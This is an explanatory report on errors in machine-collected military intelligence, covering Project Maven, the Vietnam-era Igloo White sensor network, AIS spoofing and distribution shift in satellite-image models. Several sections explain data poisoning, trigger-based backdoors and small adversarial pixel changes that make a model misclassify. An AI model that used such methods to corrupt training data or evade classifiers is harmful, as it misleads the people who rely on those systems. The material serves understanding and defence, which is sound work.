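# Manipulation and Human Bias in Machine-Collected Intelligence

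## How machines collect intelligence and where errors enter

Intelligence is information that someone has gathered and assessed for a decision-maker, such as a minister considering sanctions, a general deciding where to send a brigade or a police commander planning the week's patrols. It differs from raw data because an analyst has compared it with other information, judged how far to trust it and written down what it probably means. Services usually name the kinds of intelligence after their sources. Imagery intelligence comes from aerial and satellite pictures, signals intelligence from intercepted transmissions, open-source intelligence from publicly available material, and human intelligence from people who provide information.

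Textbooks describe intelligence work as a loop called the intelligence cycle. *Machine Learning for Intelligence* (Voutaz, 2025), a review for the Swiss defence procurement office, divides it into six steps: a decision-maker states a need, staff plan and carry out the collection, technicians process the material, analysts work out its significance, the decision-maker receives the finished product, and the decision-maker's reaction starts the next round. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), a study for two British intelligence bodies, describes a simpler cycle of four stages that overlap in practice. According to the study, artificial intelligence can enter the cycle during collection or processing.

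Machine-collected intelligence is information that sensors or software gathered, sorted or scored before a person assessed it. Sensors have gathered such information for decades. Machine learning programs now do much of the sorting and scoring. They derive their rules from examples, whereas older software followed rules that a programmer wrote.

### Extent of use in 2026

Much of what is public about such systems concerns the American Project Maven, which began in 2017 as an attempt to have software sort drone footage from the Middle East. Its successor, the Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, merges radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, electronic communications and other sources into one picture of the battlefield. According to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, commanders can use it to list targets by type, rank them by importance and produce a new list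 once damage reports arrive, all within minutes.

James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary at the Pentagon, told a conference that the Maven Smart System had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). At the same conference, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said Maven had helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran that began on 28 February. Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems, by the official count in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026). In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). These figures come from officials who want the system to spread, and counts of users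 or targets don't measure how often it was right.

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery for the American government, also asked companies in July for AI that detects geographical change anywhere in the world (Vance, 2026, *NGA Launches CSO Seeking AI-Powered Global Foundation GEOINT Change Detection Solutions*). It wants recruits with AI skills and is retraining its current staff (Novelly, 2026, *Want to join NGA?*). Outside the United States, *The Data Is the Target* (Bresnick and Probasco, 2026) names Russia, China and Israel among the states adopting AI to support military decisions, and mentions reports that Iran has used commercial models to find American bases.

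### From question to decision

Suppose a government wants to know whether a neighbouring country is preparing for war. Its imagery service has a model that counts the vehicles at a base from satellite pictures. The base and its numbers are invented, but the steps are ordinary.

Someone must first decide what to look for. A camera cannot record "preparing for war", so an official chooses something countable to stand for it, such as the number of vehicles at a particular base. That choice is debatable, since an army can also prepare by filling closed sheds with ammunition. The official must also decide whether a trailer, a wreck or a bus counts as a vehicle. An opponent cannot easily alter these choices from outside, but it can guess them, and an army that knows its rival counts trucks can move its trucks last.

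Then a sensor records the scene. People have chosen the satellite's orbit, the sharpness of its camera, the hour at which it passes and what to do with cloudy pictures, which are often discarded. The opponent has its easiest access at this stage because it owns the base. It can hide trucks under nets or set out inflatable ones without touching a computer. If the collector is a scraper, a program that copies web pages in bulk, an opponent can do the equivalent by publishing misleading pages.

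Before the model can count vehicles, it needs training data, the examples from which a learning system derives its rules. For the vehicle counter, these are several thousand older pictures. Each has a label, the answer the system treats as true, which in this case is a box around every truck with the word "truck" attached. People draw the boxes, or an older program draws them and people correct a sample. The labels can differ from ground truth, which is what was actually on the gravel when the satellite passed. Annotators work from a blurred picture and a page of instructions, and they may never learn the ground truth. The labels also depend on who wrote those instructions and who decided what to do when two annotators disagree about a shadow.

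An opponent may be able to reach this stage remotely. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, lists public datasets, shared model repositories, insiders and crowdsourced labelling as ways in, none of which requires breaking into the intelligence service. Leaving corrupted material where a future system is likely to collect it may be enough.

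Training comes next. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a catalogue of attacks that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes, describe the usual method: an algorithm adjusts the model so as to minimise a "loss function", a measure of how far the model's answers lie from the labels. In its simplest form the algorithm looks for the model f that makes this average as small as possible:

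(1/n) × [loss(f(x₁), y₁) + loss(f(x₂), y₂) + … + loss(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Each x is a picture, each y is its label, and n is the number of examples. The expression does not include ground truth, which has an influence only to the extent that the labels match it. If annotators missed every truck parked under a tree, the algorithm will reward a model for missing them too. Testing may not reveal the fault, because engineers commonly test on pictures held back from the same labelled archive.

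At this stage, people choose which pictures go in, how heavily to weigh a missed truck against a false detection, and when the model is good enough to use. An opponent can target the data, the model's internal numbers or the code, any of which may come from an outside supplier. The US National Security Agency's *AI Data Security* (2025), issued with American and allied partners, states that "an attacker who can manipulate the data can also manipulate the logic". It adds that corrupted material can damage further models built on the compromised one.

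The finished model draws boxes on new pictures and attaches a confidence score, such as 0.87, to each one. A score of 0.87 for a truck may not mean that there is an 87 percent chance the object is a truck. The model computes the score with the same learned arithmetic as the box, and it can give high scores to objects it regularly gets wrong. Someone also has to choose the score above which a box counts. For the same picture, a threshold of 0.5 might give 66 vehicles and a threshold of 0.8 only 52, so any "machine count" depends partly on a setting that a person picked. An opponent can still alter the scene that the model sees. An opponent that can also submit pictures to the model and read its output can try one disguise after another until the score drops.

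An analyst uses the count to write a judgment, for example that the garrison has probably grown since March. The analyst decides how much weight to give the count beside intercepted messages or an informant's report, and whether to mention that a model produced it. Hughes and colleagues stress that an AI output is a calculation of probability, prone to error when the data are incomplete or skewed, and that many systems are opaque, which makes it hard to see how they reached a result. The classic safeguard is to compare the output with other sources. Hershkovitz warns that this can fail because analysts and AI systems increasingly draw on the same public reference works and datasets, so an opponent who corrupts one of these may mislead both the model and the person checking it.

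The decision-maker at the end of the chain usually acts on a sentence or two, without having seen an image. They must decide how much to rely on that report and how long to wait for more. In interviews, focus groups and a simulated crisis with senior British officials, Hughes and colleagues found that decision-makers were more willing to trust AI to identify events than to explain causes, and more willing still when sources that did not use AI agreed. A vehicle count is a form of identification, so decision-makers are more likely to trust it, which is some reason to treat it with care. An opponent has little direct influence at this stage, except that provoking a sudden crisis leaves less time for checking.

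### Three sources of error

If sixty vehicles are at the base one January morning and the model counts only forty, it could have missed the other twenty for quite different reasons.

The garrison may have thrown nets over twenty trucks. This is deceptive input, a false signal or altered object that someone shows to a system in use to produce a wrong output. The nets don't change the model, which will count as well as before once they are removed. Vassilev and colleagues use the narrower term "evasion" for inputs that an attacker modifies so that a trained model misclassifies them, often through changes too slight for a person to notice.

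Or someone may have tampered with the archive a year earlier, adding pictures in which trucks with a white stripe on the roof have no box drawn around them. The model learned to ignore such trucks, and the garrison has now painted the stripe on twenty roofs. Deliberately corrupting the data a system learns from is called data poisoning. Engineers call this kind a backdoor because the fault appears only with the chosen trigger. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require the attacker to manipulate both the training data and the later inputs. Other poisoning needs no trigger and makes the model worse in general, or wrong about a few selected cases. How much corrupted material an attacker needs has to be determined by experiment. Every copy of the model contains the damage, and Hershkovitz observes that the user may never see the original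 manipulation.

*Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon*, from the Lieber Institute at the American military academy at West Point, raises the possibility that surveillance software trained on contaminated terrain data would misread features of a battlefield. The institute's *Year Ahead 2026* adds that civilian and military bodies mix, reuse and share datasets, so poisoned data meant for one system may end up in others.

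In the remaining history, nobody interfered. The service had fought in a desert and had thousands of pictures from there, so it trained its model on those. The base is covered in snow, and the model finds two in three trucks against snow. The cause is selection bias, which occurs when the data differ systematically from the population that the conclusion is about. Calling this bias "honest" means only that no one set out to corrupt the result, and the choice of pictures may still have been careless.

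All three histories produce a count of forty, so the service can't tell from the count which one occurred, and each requires a different check. The service can check for nets by looking again with another kind of sensor. To check for poisoning, it needs the provenance of its training data, the record of where each picture came from and who changed it. To check for errors caused by snow, it needs pictures of snowy bases where it knows the true count. The NSA guidance warns that material from third parties may be inaccurate through accident or malice, and an engineer who finds twenty unlabelled trucks in a purchased archive may be unable to tell which. Relabelling those pictures is easier than deciding whether to distrust everything else from the same supplier.

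Unintended bias can fall outside the scope of security work. Vassilev and colleagues exclude design flaws that cause failures without an attacker, and NIST covers bias in a separate publication. A service could therefore defend itself against every attack in their catalogue and still produce biased results.

### Bias without an opponent, and with one

NIST (2022) separates bias from random error. Random error may distort any single result but balances out on average, while bias pushes results the same way each time and can arise without prejudice or intent to discriminate. The difference matters a great deal to an organisation that habitually collects more. Suppose that single counts of the snowy base scatter around forty with a standard deviation of six. If the scatter is random and independent from picture to picture, the average of n pictures has a standard error of 6/√n, so 36 pictures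 bring it down to one. The service can now report forty vehicles, give or take one or two, but the base still holds sixty, and the extra pictures have made the wrong count look more certain.

A steady bias does little harm when analysts mostly care about change. If a model always finds two trucks in three, a rise in its count from 40 to 60 still shows that the garrison has grown by half. A bias that varies with conditions can create the appearance of change. Suppose the model finds two-thirds of a garrison's 60 trucks in snow but 95 percent on bare ground. When the snow melts in April, its count rises from 40 to 57, and an analyst may warn of a build-up of more than 40 percent though no trucks have arrived. Good intentions don't prevent this error, and knowing about the general problem may not help much. NIST locates bias in assumptions about which data to use, which models to develop and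 whether the task needs AI at all, and it cautions against assuming that human control or awareness will correct it.

An opponent can exploit such a bias. If it learns that the model does badly in snow, it can bring its trucks in during winter. If it learns that the satellite passes at half past ten, it can have them under the trees by ten. It doesn't need to forge data or break into the system, and a later investigation will find no tampering, since the pictures show real trucks in real snow. Vassilev and colleagues note that, in attacks generally, someone who cannot change the training data may still gain a good deal from seeing them, because the strongest attacks depend on knowing the system. An opponent may also be able to study an archive that the service bought or downloaded.

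Gaps in the data may also make it easier for an opponent to poison them. If an archive of 10,000 pictures has only 20 taken in snow, adding 20 snowy pictures with false labels would corrupt only about 0.2 percent of the archive, but half of the pictures the model uses to learn about trucks in winter.

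## Igloo White: false signals to the sensors on the Ho Chi Minh Trail

Between 1967 and 1973 the US Air Force tried to automate much of its intelligence collection in southern Laos with Igloo White, a network of sensors, aircraft and computers that monitored the Ho Chi Minh Trail. North Vietnam used the trail, a web of roads, paths and rivers, to send troops and supplies to the war in South Vietnam. The North Vietnamese could feed the network false signals or drive where it had no sensors, though they could not poison its training data because it did not learn from examples. The Americans could also miscount the results.

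According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004), Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had lost faith in the bombing of North Vietnam by the spring of 1966, and a group of university scientists known as the Jasons proposed a barrier of mines and battery-powered sensors instead. Laos was neutral, which ruled out large American ground forces there. *The War against Trucks* (Nalty, 2005), the Air Force's official history of the campaign, puts the cost of setting up the system, including its guided bombs and modified aircraft, at slightly over $2 billion, plus about $200 million a year to run it.

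### From a tremor to a target

Aircraft dropped more than 20,000 sensors in Laos, and 80 percent of them worked after landing, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Igloo White*. The most common type was a spike about 80 centimetres long that buried itself in the ground, leaving an antenna disguised as a plant above the surface. It contained a geophone, which measures vibration. Other sensors carried microphones and either stuck in the ground or hung from trees by their parachutes. A microphone picked up sounds from every direction at up to a kilometre, so an analyst who didn't know the local roads might fail to locate the source. A geophone could detect people walking only within about 50 metres, or less in rain forest.

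The signals were too weak to reach the computers in Thailand, so aircraft circled day and night to relay them to Nakhon Phanom air base. A unit there called Task Force Alpha ran the Infiltration Surveillance Center, whose two IBM 360/65 computers held maps of the trail and the position of every sensor.

Crews usually dropped five or six sensors in a line, or "string", so that at least three would survive. Analysts could estimate a convoy's direction, speed and size from the order in which the sensors responded. Suppose, with invented figures, that three working geophones lie 500 metres apart along a road. The first registers tremors at 21:00, the second at 21:02 and the third at 21:04. Whatever is causing them covers 500 metres in two minutes, or 15 kilometres an hour. If each geophone stays active for four minutes, the column is about a kilometre long, or roughly ten trucks if they drive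 100 metres apart. The lead truck should reach a bend five kilometres past the last sensor at 21:24.

Each step rests on an assumption. Twenty trucks driving 50 metres apart would produce the same four minutes of tremors as ten driving 100 metres apart. The prediction also fails if the drivers stop or the road has a fork that the map doesn't show.

In a technique called Commando Bolt, jets then bombed a chosen point on the road at the predicted time, often without seeing a truck. Brigadier General William Evans told reporters in 1971 that the sensors were "listening—not viewing—devices" and that aircraft therefore used weapons that covered an area. Whether those weapons hit anything was often guesswork. *USAF Operations in Laos* (Clay, 1972), an internal Air Force study, reports that bad weather completely hid the results of nearly 40 percent of the Commando Bolt strikes on trucks between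 July 1970 and March 1971.

Tips from this chain led to only a minority of the trucks that the Air Force claimed to have destroyed. In the dry season of 1969–70, Task Force Alpha passed only about 4 percent of the truck movements it processed to the airborne command post, which passed an eighth of those, or one movement in 200, to a pilot. By Clay's figures, such tips produced under 1 percent of the claimed trucks. By March and April 1971 the unit was passing on about 30 percent, and the tips led to about a fifth of the claims. The biggest share of the claims came from gunships, slow aircraft with side-firing cannon, whose crews mostly found trucks with their own infrared and television equipment. A false signal to a ground sensor could waste a bomb, but the Air Force counted a truck as destroyed only when an aircrew reported it.

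### Documented tricks and doubtful ones

There is good evidence that North Vietnamese soldiers found and removed sensors, because the microphones recorded them doing it. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes a tape the Air Force played to a Senate committee, in which a work crew chops down a tree to reach a sensor in its branches and the tree falls on them. On another recording, a sergeant sends a soldier up a tree for a sensor's parachute because he wants the cloth for his girlfriend's dress. According to Nalty's summary of an account by Dinh Duc Thieu, a North Vietnamese general, the troops believed they could recognise a sensor drop because the aircraft dived at a shallower angle than on a bombing run and the object fell more slowly. They could then search the area. A removed sensor went quiet, as did one whose battery failed.

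Nalty also states as fact that the North Vietnamese set up fake truck parks. They built the trucks from canvas or wood and hid them just badly enough for pilots to notice them without suspecting a trick. They also sometimes put cans of fuel in wrecked trucks. When gunfire lit the fuel, the blaze blinded infrared equipment and looked like a truck burning. Nalty worked from military records and prisoner interrogations, so this is much better evidence than a veteran's anecdote, but he gives no figure for how often either trick succeeded. Both tricks targeted aircrews and cameras, as similar tricks now target image-recognition models. A canvas truck would not have set off a geophone, because it could not shake the ground.

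There is little evidence that the enemy used false sounds to fool the sensors. Nalty says that troops who knew roughly where the sensors lay could deceive them, "perhaps" by playing a recording of truck noises, but he cites no particular incident. The trick would have been more likely to work against a sensor with only a microphone than against a combined sensor, which also had a geophone and let analysts listen in when the ground shook. Analysts also had to deal with accidental false sounds. Colonel Lee Burcham, who was in charge of targeting at Task Force Alpha, recalled that voices on a tape might turn out to be radio interference from an airfield in Thailand or the Saigon police.

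The most popular stories have the least evidence behind them. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the North Vietnamese drove animals along the trail and hung buckets of urine in the trees to mislead the sensors, but it cites no witness, document or date for either. Most of the sensors measured sound or vibration, so urine could have affected only the "people sniffer", a chemical detector. The animal story is more plausible, since the magazine lists wildlife, especially frogs, among the ordinary causes of false alarms. But the sensor record could hardly show whether it happened, because a geophone responds in much the same way to a buffalo driven by a soldier as to one that has wandered onto the road.

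The North Vietnamese probably harmed American estimates more by avoiding the sensors than by deceiving them. In early 1971, South Vietnamese troops invaded part of the trail in Operation Lam Son 719 and found more usable roads than the Americans had expected, including routes that pilots above 1,500 feet could not see. That February, the American command in Vietnam reported in a message that the sensors on Route 110A, treated as the gateway for trucks entering Cambodia, had detected 11 vehicles in all. The command suggested that the supplies were travelling down a nearby river instead.

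This was selection bias, since the sensors sampled traffic on roads the Americans already knew about. The bias also affected the campaign's headline estimate. The Air Force calculated that 60,518 tons of supplies entered Laos between October 1970 and April 1971 and that only 7,070 tons, about 12 percent, got through to South Vietnam and Cambodia. It based the second figure almost entirely on sensors along known exit roads. Clay calls that figure a lower limit and mentions one area near the border where about 5,000 more tons had apparently gone in than come out.

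### When a hit counted as a kill

The Air Force claimed about 6,000 trucks destroyed or damaged in the dry season of 1968–69, about 10,000 in 1969–70 and 20,926 in 1970–71. The last total was larger than the number of trucks American intelligence believed North Vietnam owned. Photographs continued to show thousands of trucks in North Vietnam, and convoys were still moving through Laos.

Much of the growth came from the AC-130, the largest of the gunships. From late 1970 its crews reported a truck as destroyed whenever a 40-millimetre shell hit it directly, whether or not it caught fire. If a shell landed just short, they counted the truck as damaged. No higher headquarters had ordered this rule. Clay says the crews adopted it "inexplicably", but he also reports that they had new incendiary ammunition and thought one hit would be enough.

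Near the end of the season the Air Force tested the assumption at Bien Hoa, a base in South Vietnam, by having AC-130s fire at standard American trucks. Near misses did little worse than flatten tyres. Direct hits that caused no fire or explosion did not destroy the trucks, and some did damage that a mechanic could easily repair. The Air Force then changed the rule so that a truck had to burn or explode to count as destroyed.

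It did not correct the season's official total, but it estimated what the new rule would have produced. The AC-130s' count of destroyed trucks would have fallen from 10,112 to 4,595, and their count of damaged trucks would have risen from 2,629 to 6,137. The crews' reports had already shown signs of the problem. Between 1969–70 and 1970–71, the number of trucks claimed doubled, but the visible evidence of destruction declined. Crews reported about 22,000 fires and secondary explosions in attacks on trucks in the first season, or 2.2 per truck claimed, and about 16,000 in the second, or 0.8 per truck.

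Photographs were an imperfect check on claimed truck kills. Between December 1969 and June 1970, reconnaissance crews could confirm 171, or 3.6 percent, of the 4,747 claimed kills they were asked to check. Some of the coordinates were wrong, since maps of southern Laos could be out by several kilometres, and the North Vietnamese dragged wrecks under the trees. A missing wreck was therefore weak evidence that a truck had survived. Even allowing for these problems, the commander of the reconnaissance wing thought the photographs should have shown far more wrecks.

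Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes Senate staff who found in 1971 that most officials, including Air Force officers, discounted the claims by about 30 percent. The Central Intelligence Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency cut them by 75 percent, using a formula the magazine calls arbitrary. Two estimates that did not rely on aircrew reports came close to the 75 percent reduction.

| Estimate for the 1970–71 dry season | Trucks | Where it comes from |
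|---|---|---|
| Claimed destroyed or damaged | 20,926 | Aircrew reports |
| Claimed destroyed | 16,226 | Aircrew reports |
| All claims less 30 percent | about 14,600 | Officials' informal discount |
| Destroyed under the stricter rule | about 11,000 | Air Force recalculation |
| Trucks that entered Laos and did not return | about 6,000 | 4,500 from sensors, plus 1,500 for undetected entries or trucks already in Laos |
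| Trucks North Vietnam requested from its allies | 5,000–6,000 | Requests for the following year, not all for use in Laos |
| All claims less 75 percent | about 5,200 | CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency formula |

If North Vietnam really lost about 6,000 trucks in Laos, the claim of 16,226 destroyed was too high by about 10,200. The change of rule removes 5,517 of those, or 54 percent. Enemy deception is only one possible cause of the other 4,700 or so. A truck could burn and still yield an engine or axles for another. Two crews might have claimed the same vehicle, or a crew might have fired at an abandoned wreck. Clay found some signs of attacks on wrecks but points out that most attacks were on moving trucks, which limits how much wrecks and wooden dummies can explain. Nobody measured the share due to deception, and the figures support only the conclusion that it was smaller than the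 share due to the rule.

The division depends on the figure of 6,000, which depends on the sensors. If many more trucks entered on roads without sensors, true losses could have been higher, and if they reached 11,000, the rule would account for the entire error. The division also depends on comparing losses only with trucks destroyed, which is reasonable because a damaged truck may not need replacing. If losses are compared with the combined total of destroyed and damaged trucks, the new rule makes much less difference, because it mostly reclassified trucks between those two categories.

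The Air Force had introduced the stricter rule to make its figures more reliable, but a wreck with a can of fuel inside would still satisfy it, because the wreck would burn when a shell hit it.

The admissions carry some weight because the study bears the name of General Lucius Clay. He had commanded the Seventh Air Force, which ran the campaign, throughout the 1970–71 season. But the study belonged to a series meant to identify problems, and its preface says the series made little effort to balance them with achievements.

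### Why the Air Force defended the system

The sensors did detect trucks, including at night and in cloud, when pilots and cameras often could not. General William McBride, a former head of Task Force Alpha, revisited the center during the 1970–71 season and concluded that it was locating and tracking vehicles with a delay of less than five minutes. In 1968, commanders had diverted sensors to the besieged Marine base at Khe Sanh, where even the Marines, who had opposed the barrier, found them very effective at tracking the enemy. After the 1968–69 season, the Seventh Air Force collected 159 replies to a questionnaire about the system. According to Nalty, 73 percent rated Task Force Alpha's contribution as valuable or highly valuable, but only 35 percent called its intelligence entirely accurate. Some respondents worked at Task Force Alpha, and none had a count of the real traffic to check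 its intelligence against.

The Air Force historian Eduard Mark later found that the truck claims roughly corresponded to the number of trucks that North Vietnam imported. He thought this made the claims a reasonable starting point for discussion but did not prove them. Nalty is more doubtful. North Vietnam greatly increased its truck orders in 1971, but 80 percent of the Soviet vehicles arrived at least six weeks before it invaded the South in March 1972, so it was more likely preparing for future losses than replacing past ones.

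In 1970, headquarters in the Pacific pointed out that claims far exceeded the number of trucks the sensors had detected entering Laos. The Seventh Air Force replied, correctly, that the sensors missed a large part of the traffic. That might have explained the discrepancy, but the Air Force was using the same kind of sensors to show how little was getting through. Clay observes that sensors unable to count the trucks entering Laos could not count those leaving it either.

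The 1972 invasion showed that tanks, artillery and large stocks of supplies had come down the trail without the Americans noticing how much was moving. C. V. Sturdevant, an Air Force analyst, told Clay in May 1972 that the estimates had been wrong because the sensors covered only the known roads, not because the sensors themselves had failed. Adequate coverage would have required many more sensors and far more scouting to find out where to put them.

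### Ships that report their own positions

A truck on the trail could not avoid shaking the ground, but the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which analysts now use to follow shipping around the world, relies on radio messages that are much easier to fake. Ships broadcast their identity, position, course and speed, mainly to avoid collisions, and shore stations and satellites collect the messages. The position in a message is whatever the sender's equipment reports. Standard AIS messages carry no digital signature, so a receiver cannot verify that the identity number belongs to the sender or that the ship is where the message puts it. Someone with a transmitter and suitable software can invent a ship, and someone who can insert data into a website that pools AIS messages may not need a transmitter.

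*Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks* (Bjorn Bergman, 2021), a study for the environmental groups SkyTruth and Global Fishing Watch, found false tracks for about a hundred warships. One showed the British aircraft carrier HMS Queen Elizabeth and its escorts heading towards the Irish Sea in September 2020, but satellite images showed empty water at the reported position.

A crew can also broadcast a false position unknowingly. AIS normally takes a ship's position from a satellite navigation receiver, which a stronger false signal from nearby can mislead. During the fighting between Israel and Iran in June 2025, interference of this kind disrupted the reported positions of hundreds of ships a day around the Strait of Hormuz. Reuters reported that tracking data had placed one tanker, the Front Eagle, on land in Iran on 15 June, two days before it collided with another tanker,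 the Adalynn. This does not establish that interference contributed to the collision, which the United Arab Emirates blamed on a navigational misjudgement.

A map is enough to expose a false AIS track that puts a tanker on dry land. The most useful second sensor for checking a plausible track at sea is satellite radar, which sends out pulses and measures their echoes, so it works at night, through cloud and without the ship's cooperation. A steel hull returns a strong echo. If AIS reports a large ship where the radar shows only water, the report is probably false, and an echo with no AIS message may be a ship that has switched off its transmitter. The radar image and the AIS report must be close together in time, because a ship at 15 knots moves more than four and a half kilometres in ten minutes. Radar also has trouble distinguishing tankers of the same size, so the check can miss a false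 identity if a real ship of that size is at the reported position.

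## Image recognition: a failed missile test and patterns that deceive

The vehicle counter that missed trucks in snow was an invented example, but the US Air Force has had a real failure of the same kind. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (2021) made it public by reporting remarks by Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior intelligence officer on the service's staff.

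Simpson described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. The program was trained on data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle. The Air Force then gave it data from a second sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson estimated that the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", while it reported about 90 percent confidence. He blamed the Air Force rather than the algorithm, saying "we fed it the wrong training data."

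The account rests on one general's remarks. As reported, they don't specify the number of pictures, or whether 25 percent was the share of missiles found or the share of alarms that were correct. Some retellings go beyond the remarks. Air Force Times later described the 25 percent as accuracy "in real conditions", though Simpson had spoken only of a test with a different sensor.

### How the training pictures produced the failure

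A picture taken at an angle shows the long side and nose of a missile on its launcher, and perhaps a shadow underneath. From above, the missile may look like little more than a narrow strip on top of a truck. If all the training pictures show the missile's side, training does not penalise the program for relying on it.

The number of missiles may also have mattered. A program trained only on pictures of single missiles hasn't learned to separate two that lie close together, and might draw one box around both. The angle, the number of missiles and the sensor all changed at once, so Simpson's account doesn't show how much each contributed.

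Many recognition programs calculate their confidence by adding up the evidence for an object into a total, z, and converting it into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). A total of 2.2 gives a score of 0.90. The formula does not account for how much the new picture resembles the training pictures, so an unfamiliar picture that happens to produce a large total gets a high score.

Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator whom Defense One cites, calls programs that can't cope outside a narrow set of conditions "brittle". Collecting pictures from more angles is the obvious remedy, but the Air Force can't easily photograph Russian or Chinese missiles from every side, as a driverless-car company can film more pedestrians. Developers increasingly fill the gaps with synthetic pictures generated from real ones. An archive of overhead views alone wouldn't have solved the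 problem. *Training Domain-invariant Object Detector Faster with Feature Replay and Slow Learner* (2021) cites earlier research in which models trained on straight-down satellite pictures did worse on slanted ones.

### The cost of a change in place, date or weather

Engineers call the general problem distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a system learned under and those it works in. If P(x, y) is the probability of encountering a picture x whose correct label is y, a shift has occurred whenever P differs between the training archive and the field. Selection bias in the archive is one cause, but a shift can also arise after engineers have built a representative archive, because the seasons change or an army buys new trucks.

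In *Benchmarking Object Detectors under Real-World Distribution Shifts in Satellite Imagery*, Al-Emadi, Yang and Ofli (2025) measured how a change of place affects object detectors, programs that draw boxes around objects and name them. They sorted satellite pictures, in which one pixel covers about 30 centimetres of ground, into tropical, dry and temperate zones and kept the 16 kinds of object common to all three. They then trained six detectors and compared their results on pictures from the training zone with their results on pictures from other zones. They scored the detectors by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100, rises when a detector finds objects and boxes them accurately, and falls when it raises false alarms.

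| Target zone | Loss of score after training on one other zone | Loss of score after training on both other zones |
|---|---|---|
| Tropical | 36–49% | 24–39% |
| Dry | 7–25% | 6–19% |
| Temperate | 41–56% | 29–47% |

The ranges cover the six detectors. The strongest, Grounding DINO, scored 13.1 in the temperate zone when it had trained there, 7.1 when it had trained on one other zone instead, and 9.3 when it had trained on two others. More varied training therefore helped, although the second zone probably also added pictures, which may explain some of the gain. Scores were low even in zones where the detectors had trained, so the percentages measure declines from already mediocre performance.

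Newer and larger models have not removed the problem. *EarthShift* (Doerksen and Kerner, 2026) tested eight geospatial foundation models, which are large models trained on vast amounts of satellite data and then adapted to particular uses. Across 11 tasks and five kinds of shift, including changes of place, period and sensor, the models did around 20 percent worse outside their training conditions. Neither model size nor training method made a consistent difference, and general-purpose image models were about as robust.

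An average can hide a much larger loss in one region. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) describes models trained to sort satellite pictures from 2003 to 2013 into 62 kinds of land use, then tested on pictures from 2016 to 2018. Average accuracy dropped by 7 percent, but accuracy on pictures from Africa dropped by 30 percent. Averages can also hide errors on rare objects. In *Transferability and operational reliability of a Prithvi crop classification foundation model* (2026), overall accuracy fell from 0.646 to 0.402 with distance from the model's American training data. Measures that gave every crop equal weight were lower still because the model missed the less common ones. This is a particular concern for intelligence services, which are often searching for something rare.

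Simpson's combination of low accuracy and high confidence also appears under controlled conditions. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on top of each of 16 image models, then degraded the test pictures with simulated cloud, sensor noise and motion blur at five levels of severity. Mean accuracy fell from 0.84 on clean pictures to 0.34 at the third level of cloud and 0.15 at the fifth. At the fifth level of the other two, it was 0.47 with blur and 0.08 with sensor noise. The fifth level of cloud covers the whole picture, so a person might do badly there too. But as the pictures got worse, almost every model's confidence exceeded its accuracy by a growing margin.

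A common precaution is to have a person review the pictures with the lowest confidence scores. Lehmann and colleagues simulated this by removing the least confident tenth of the answers. As the simulated damage increased, the benefit shrank to nothing, because many of the wrong answers had high scores. Under these conditions, models trained on satellite pictures were more overconfident than models trained on ordinary photographs, but the two groups also differed in design and size, and the study doesn't show which difference was responsible.

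### Project Maven against soldiers

The best-known public figures for a military system in service come from a 2024 Bloomberg report on Project Maven. According to Nordot's summary, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, while Maven did so closer to 60 percent of the time, and only 30 percent in snow. Air Force Times, which attributes the figures to Pentagon data, gives Maven's rate as 60 percent for objects overall and under 30 percent in adverse conditions such as bad weather. If the figures mean the share of tanks found, soldiers would miss 16 tanks in 100 and Maven would miss about 40, or 70 in snow. Neither summary gives a figure for soldiers in snow, so it is unknown how they compare with Maven there.

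The figures are old, and the system has since changed and spread, so they are a poor guide to how well it recognised targets in Iran in 2026. No newer official figures appear to be public. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reported a higher figure from earlier, about 80 percent accuracy for people, vehicles and types of building a week into the first combat trials. The difference doesn't establish that Maven got worse, because accuracy depends on the objects and pictures in the test.

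The Army designed its use of the system around a human check. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 exercise in North Carolina in which the software scanned satellite pictures, picked out a decommissioned tank and prompted soldiers to confirm it. The system sent a message to a rocket launcher only after they had done so. This check can catch a false target, but it is much less useful for finding a tank the software has missed, unless someone also looks through the pictures in which the software found nothing.

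### How a small change crosses a decision boundary

An opponent can create such failures on purpose. To a computer, a grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels is a list of 10,000 numbers, or one point in a space of 10,000 dimensions. Training divides this space into regions, such as "vehicle" and "no vehicle", and the surface between them is the decision boundary. In the simplest kind of model, the side on which a picture falls depends on a weighted sum of its pixels:

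z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Each x is the brightness of a pixel from 0 to 1, each w is a weight the model has learned, and b is a constant. The model classifies a picture as a vehicle when z is above zero. For example, if every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, a picture of a truck might have a z of 1.5, which the earlier formula converts into a score of 0.82. A viewer would hardly notice if each pixel changed by 0.02 in the direction that lowers z. Each change lowers z by only 0.0002, but 10,000 of them lower it by 2. The new z is −0.5, the score is 0.38, and the model no longer classifies the truck as a vehicle. Changes of the same size in random directions would mostly cancel out, typically moving z by about 0.02.

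Modern networks are far more complicated than this, but they also combine many small contributions. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that image changes too small for a person to see could make such networks give wrong answers with high confidence.

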